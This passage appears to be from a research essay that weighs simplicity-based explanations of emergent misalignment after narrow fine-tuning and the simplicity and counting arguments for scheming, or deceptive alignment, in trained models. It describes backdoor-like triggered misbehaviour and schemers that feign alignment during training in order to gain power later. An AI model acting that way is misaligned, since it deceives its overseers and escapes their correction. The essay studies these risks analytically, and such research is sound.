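A description-length theory can accommodate this. A model that misbehaves everywhere predicts the harmless examples poorly. With enough of these examples, a condition limiting when the model misbehaves saves more bits than it takes to describe, as in the crossover from a shortcut to a better feature. The theory can also explain why the misbehaviour was broad once triggered. "Behave badly when the sea comes up" may be shorter than "put poison in fish recipes and otherwise behave", for the reason given earlier.

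But nobody measured these bits, and the same explanation does not easily account for the earlier mixing experiment, where five harmless examples for every harmful one failed to make the model's misbehaviour conditional. The experiments used different models and data, so the number of bits needed to encode a condition may have differed, but that is a guess made after seeing both results. The explanation fits some details even less well. A trade-off between bits and loss does not obviously explain why, on one question, GPT-4o's conditional misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, a pattern that held across repeated training runs.

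The conditions themselves are also hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that induce a Hitler persona, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model later adopted the persona almost every time it received this instruction, but it also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Counting the bits in an English description of the condition would therefore not have measured the condition the model learned.

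### How robust the effect is

Several papers from 2026 find that emergent misalignment is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Soligo and colleagues' much smaller models all became misaligned, but they were trained on harmful advice, so the two results don't conflict. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what is bad about undisclosed security flaws. If so, those models would either lack the concept that the insecure code illustrates or need a long description to specify it.

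The timing fits the simplicity explanation less well. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable. If "behave badly" were the simplest way to fit the data, we would expect it to appear at the beginning, as the simple feature did in the digit experiments. This evidence isn't decisive, because "detectable" here means statistically significant, and a smaller shift could have come earlier. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model and concluded that the task and the misalignment were too closely tied for early stopping to be a simple remedy.

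Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on harmful and harmless financial advice. About 40 harmless examples seemed to cure the model's misalignment and even protect it from later harmful training, which would have been an order effect like those in the maze agents. But the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, harmful training made the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that the effect of a superficial property of the data can be mistaken for a fact about how models generalize.

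### Explanations from similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this broad misalignment is ordinary generalization from similar examples. They averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

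That correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because each data point averages up to 20 prompts and the reported layer is the one that worked best. But the pattern appeared across many layers, and it is a problem for premise 5. A model that had simply learned "behave badly" would not be expected to behave better as prompts became less like the training data.

Li and colleagues also question whether models have a single concept of bad behaviour. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Rewriting the same content from one format into the other also changed the amount of misalignment.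 If each kind of data activates its own version of "bad", a forecaster has to identify that version before calculating any description lengths.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. Models represent more features than they have separate directions for, so the directions overlap. If the features for careless medical advice and malice have a similarity of 0.3, training that raises the first by 1 unit also raises the second by 0.3, whether or not malice helps to fit the data. In several models, features tied to fine-tuning data that causes misalignment were closer to harmful features than those tied to harmless data. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples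 at random did.

The overlap could explain why the general solution has a small norm, in which case the two accounts describe the same fact. But their predictions can also differ. Overlap predicts some spread even where a narrow solution would be just as short, while the simplicity account gives no particular reason to expect it. Comparing them would require applying both to the same models and data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, says it is still contested why narrow data generalize so broadly.

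### Forecasts so far

None of these studies used a measure of simplicity to predict a new case before anyone had observed it, and Soligo and colleagues say they haven't validated their measures for prediction. In three set-ups, they found that the solution models learn is also the more efficient and robust one. This is a measured correlation, the second grade on the scale used earlier, though it rests on very few cases. The verbal argument that "behave badly" is shorter belongs to the first grade.

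The methods that come closest to forecasting use similarity or learned predictors. Li and colleagues could compute their distances before fine-tuning, but they picked the best layer afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations that questions produced before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across those questions. However, they fitted their formula to the scores of models they had already fine-tuned.

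Schreiber and Goldstein's models would be a good test of the simplicity explanation. For a few of them, a forecaster could train a penalized narrow solution and an unpenalized solution, then set a rule for how large the gaps in loss, norm and robustness must be before misalignment spreads. The forecaster would then use the rule to predict which of the remaining models become misaligned after training on insecure code, since most of them do not.

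## The simplicity argument for scheming

A scheming model performs well in training in order to gain power later for a goal its trainers did not intend. During training, it behaves like a model that wants what the trainers want, so only an inductive bias can favour one over the other. A model that understands its situation has far more candidate goals than the mouse's two, because it can earn full reward as a means to almost any goal.

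Hubinger and colleagues introduced the modern version of this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), under the name deceptive alignment. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that it is the default outcome of machine learning, partly because schemers are simple. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined that argument at length. It has four premises:

1. Training favours models with short descriptions.
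2. The goal is a distinct part of that description, and the other parts are equally long in every model that does well.
3. Some goals that would lead to scheming have shorter descriptions than the intended goal.
4. The saving on the goal outweighs what scheming costs in extra reasoning.

If all four are true, training tends to produce schemers.

### Three models with perfect training records

Hubinger illustrates the argument with three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal cares about something else but obeys because he fears hell. The corresponding models are internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned. Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model must fully understand what the trainers want, so all three models behave perfectly during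 training.

He then splits a model's description length into three parts:

$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{world model}) + L(\text{search}) + L(\text{goal})$$

The world model contains what the model knows, and the search procedure finds ways to reach a goal. All three models need both, so they differ only in the length of the goal's description. The internally aligned model must encode everything the trainers want. The corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to where its world model represents their wishes, but a short pointer can pick out the wrong thing, as when a duckling raised by people takes the first thing it sees for its mother. The schemer can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to describe. A more complicated intended goal therefore makes the two aligned models longer but leaves the schemer's length unchanged.

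Suppose the full specification takes 500 bits, an accurate pointer 60 and the simplest long-term goal 20. If every extra bit halves a model's probability, the schemer is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as likely as the model with the pointer. The world model may take up billions of bits, but it cancels out of this ratio.

Hubinger doesn't claim to know the real difference, and describes developers as some number of bits "underwater". A simple measure such as combining several models might make up for 10 bits, but 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training. He makes a separate case for scheming in which the outcome depends on the path training takes, as it did for the maze agents whose early goals persisted.

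### Counting goals

Simplicity arguments are easy to confuse with counting arguments. In the general form of a counting argument given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Take a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it has to want gold coins now, or want the reward, or want something that nearly always comes with them. A schemer could want paperclips, stamps or almost anything else, provided it wants them in the long run. According to the counting argument, more goals lead to scheming than not, so training will probably pick one that does.

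That argument doesn't involve simplicity, and the two arguments can lead to different conclusions. If the intended goal took 50 bits to describe and each of a billion scheming goals took 100, the scheming goals together would be about a million times less likely than the intended one. But a single scheming goal could be more likely than the intended one if its description were short enough.

Parameter volume links the counting argument to the simplicity argument, because solutions with shorter codes fill more of the parameter space. If a model stores its goal in 20 random bits, 32,768 settings of those bits produce a goal that needs particular values for 5 of them, but only 256 produce a goal that needs particular values for 12. Counting settings therefore ranks goals in the same order as measuring their code length. The probability of scheming is the sum of the probabilities of all the goals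 that lead to it.

This link makes it easy to argue in a circle. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes call a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, as when they call "the murderer is a man" simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If schemers are simple only in that sense, their simplicity can't be a reason to expect them. The argument needs a measure of simplicity chosen independently of how likely training is to produce a schemer.

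Carlsmith also separates two versions of the counting argument. He doesn't know how to justify the strict version, which treats every individual model that earns high reward as equally likely. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is weak evidence about where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. Training might also overcome a very large ratio. If there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the options, 100 steps would be enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps help only if training favors non-schemers in some way, and reward doesn't favor them if schemers earn just as much.

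Carlsmith gives the most weight to a version he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them all. He describes this argument as "unprincipled and informal".

### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. One of their examples is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training sums has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other sum, yet trained networks generalize.

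Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to behave this way. These classifiers scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%, and many had weights close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how one divides the outcomes. Applied to the six faces of a die, it gives each a probability of one in six, but applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. Similarly, dividing the outcomes into "schemer" and "not a schemer" gives scheming a probability of one half, while listing all possible goals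 gives it a probability near one.

Hubinger replied that counting functions is indeed a mistake, but that his argument counts algorithms. If a set of points lies on a straight line, only one function continues the line, while countless others pass through the points and then depart from it. But a great many programs compute the line, because the instructions for it are short and the remaining bits can be anything. A program that memorizes the points needs those bits to store them. If we count programs, we should therefore expect a learner to find the line, and the parallel with overfitting fails.

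This is a good reply to the overfitting objection, and it fits the experiments in which random weights produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. But it doesn't show that schemers outnumber other models when we count weight settings instead of functions. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the weight space of neural networks well enough to do that count. In his 2022 talk, he counted "essentially only one" internally aligned model, which can't be a count of weight settings, since many settings compute the same function.

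Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to assign overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had evidence about how networks behave. The evidence has since ruled out overfitting, but it bears on scheming only if we know why networks don't overfit. Perhaps training favours some property that generalizing networks have. The critics would then need to show that schemers lack this property, even though a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Simplicity is an obvious candidate for the property, so the dispute returns to the four premises.

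Belrose and Pope also offer a parallel for simplicity. An overfitting network could give the same answer to everything outside the training set, and a constant is about as simple as a function can be. This parallel is much weaker, because the network would still have to store the training answers. That takes about 14,000 bits for the 992 sums, whereas a short program can add any two numbers. Carlsmith similarly objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function doesn't seem simple.

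They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rebutting the arguments for scheming isn't enough to support such a low number, which would require evidence that training works against scheming. They briefly suggest two reasons to think it does. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which may make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes slowly with the input, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. But language models can reason at length by writing out their steps, and small cues can greatly change their behaviour, as they did in the model fine-tuned on poisoned fish recipes.

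### Whether there is a separate goal to shorten

Premise 2 requires the goal to be a component that training could shorten without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have such a component. In their view, a network learns many habits that become active in different contexts, and "goal" is a label that observers apply to the resulting behaviour. A separate goal component would also be inefficient, because the rest of the network would need to be able to serve goals it never had in training, and training usually does better by specializing the network.

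Even an explicit objective inside a system may not govern what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, rather than start blackmailing people to prevent lawsuits.

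Carlsmith answers that people do have explicit goals that explain their behaviour. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to be there and have worked out that the flight will get them there. He thinks that if AI systems plan in this way, their goals are real enough for scheming to make sense. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if they are goal-directed only in a looser sense. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide neatly into three parts either. He uses the division as a simplification and expects the conclusions to hold for real models.

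Whether compression favors a schemer depends on whether the description of its goal or of the whole system has to be short. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that discussions of simplicity usually refer to the goal in isolation, and not to all the weights involved in pursuing it. Training changes all the weights, so the relevant length should be that of the whole system. A schemer therefore has the advantage only if its shorter goal saves more bits than it takes to encode everything that only a schemer needs.

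The possible saving looks small. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer saves hardly any of those parameters, because it also has to understand honesty to know what the trainers want. The relevant measure is the extra length a goal adds once the model has the concept, much as the simplicity explanation of emergent misalignment measures a behaviour relative to a pretrained model.

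Suppose a goal is only a pointer to a concept the model already has. With $2^{50}$ concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. A non-scheming goal with an average pointer would therefore be at most 50 bits longer than the simplest scheming goal. At one parameter per bit, those 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

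Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a shorter algorithm frees parameters for earning more reward, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would add almost no reward. If training instead behaved like random sampling, with each bit halving a model's probability, 50 bits would make the schemer about $10^{15}$ times as likely, however small a share of the model's capacity they took up. Nobody has measured how much each bit in a goal's description affects what training finds in a large model.

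The schemer's simplicity advantage is also easy to lose. Three 16-bit weights can hold 48 bits, so a schemer that needs more than about three additional weights at full precision has no advantage. Hubinger argues that it needs none, because it can use its existing search procedure to work out that pleasing the trainers serves its goal. The conclusion then exists only in its activations, which requires computation but doesn't add to the model's description length. Carlsmith thinks that reasoning about the value of reward, or about when to stop cooperating, might well require parameters of its own. A schemer also has to identify what the trainers want. If it does this by storing a pointer to their wishes, its description is longer than the corrigibly aligned model's, which has the same pointer but no separate goal.

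Mallen and Shlegeris raise the possibility that simplicity could instead turn a schemer into a model that only seeks reward. If the opportunity to defect never arises in training, the circuitry that makes the model defect does nothing to earn reward, and removing it would shorten the model's description. On this account, the simplest whole system might be misaligned without being a schemer.

### A penalty on computation time

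A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the behaviour the trainers want, while an internally aligned model can pursue what they want directly. Hubinger agrees that this makes schemers slower. If training penalizes computation as well as description length, premise 4 could fail even when the schemer's description is shorter.

Whether the schemer is still favored depends on the size of the penalty on computation. Suppose the earlier schemer, with its 40-bit advantage, uses 1% more computation because of its extra reasoning. If each doubling of computation counts as much as one bit, the penalty is about 0.014 bits and the schemer keeps nearly all of its advantage. If each additional 1% counts as much as 100 bits, the penalty is larger than the advantage and the schemer is no longer favored.

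Hubinger doubts that such a penalty will protect anyone, because he thinks it makes models worse. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data performed worst on new data. He argues that larger models can use more computation to run a simpler algorithm, and that developers will build them because they generalize better. But a smaller model has fewer parameters to describe an algorithm, as well as less computation to run it, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference for speed by itself harms generalization.

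An ordinary network also performs the same amount of computation on each token regardless of its weights. Hubinger notes that model size is usually a hard limit rather than a gradual penalty. Training then doesn't penalize extra reasoning until that reasoning takes up capacity the model could have used to get more reward.

Developers can directly penalize long reasoning in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Hubinger expects that a penalty on average computation would discourage deception on easy inputs, where the model can answer without it, but might not on hard inputs that call for complex reasoning anyway. Carlsmith is more hopeful and regards the extra reasoning that scheming requires as a key reason why training might avoid schemers. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he called simplicity arguments weak, mainly because he thinks this extra reasoning matters more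 than the simplicity of a schemer's goal.

But a strong penalty on computation wouldn't necessarily favour the intended goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that it could favour a patchwork of context-specific habits over both schemers and reward-seekers. In their model of training, all three can earn the maximum reward, and simplicity, the number of possible goals and speed separately influence which one emerges. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that the model leaves out an important possibility, which is that an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

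### Evidence and possible measurements

Premise 1 has the most experimental support. Small networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and image classifiers often rely on the simpler of two features. These results concern functions and features, so they support premise 1 only in a general way. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses singular learning theory, the source of the LLC, to argue that training could find a simpler, less aligned solution and perhaps stay there, even when aligned behaviour is the unique best solution for the data. The theory shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in a large model.

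No experiment has established premise 2 for large language models. Researchers could test it by trying to change what a model pursues across many tasks without reducing its ability to plan. If changing the same few weights were enough to give the model many different goals, a separate goal component would be more plausible. If every new goal required changes throughout the network, we would learn little about what training favours by comparing the lengths of isolated goals.

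Premise 3 has no direct support. Its strongest form, in which training selects very hard for the simplest long-term goal, has the odd implication that a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that were the shortest goal to specify. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. The agents that learned wrong goals in the CoinRun and maze experiments pursued things they had encountered in training, such as keys or a corner, though these agents were too limited to scheme. Prominence in training may make a goal shorter to specify, but this would also apply to the intended goal and to reward itself, which are prominent too.

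Strong selection for simplicity could even remove the motive for scheming. A schemer cooperates partly so that training will leave its goal intact. If training kept simplifying the goal anyway, cooperation wouldn't protect it.

There is little evidence on long-term goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats them as one of the requirements for deceptive alignment, and identifies goal misgeneralization that leads to undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain factor. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues studied training in which always complying and complying only when observed earned the same reward. The outcome depended on traits implanted earlier, and a control model mostly did not learn to comply only when observed. This is a reason to measure a goal's simplicity relative to the model that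 enters training, instead of using one ranking of goals for all models.

Researchers could test Premise 4 on models already built to study scheming. They could compare each one with an ordinary model that started from the same weights and earns the same reward. On the training tasks, they would measure how much noise the weights tolerate, how far the weights have moved, and how much reasoning each model needs. If the schemers consistently had shorter descriptions of the whole change in their weights and needed little extra reasoning, that would be the first real support for the premise. Deliberately built schemers may be less efficient than any that training would produce by itself, so a longer description would be weaker evidence against the premise than a shorter one would be for it.
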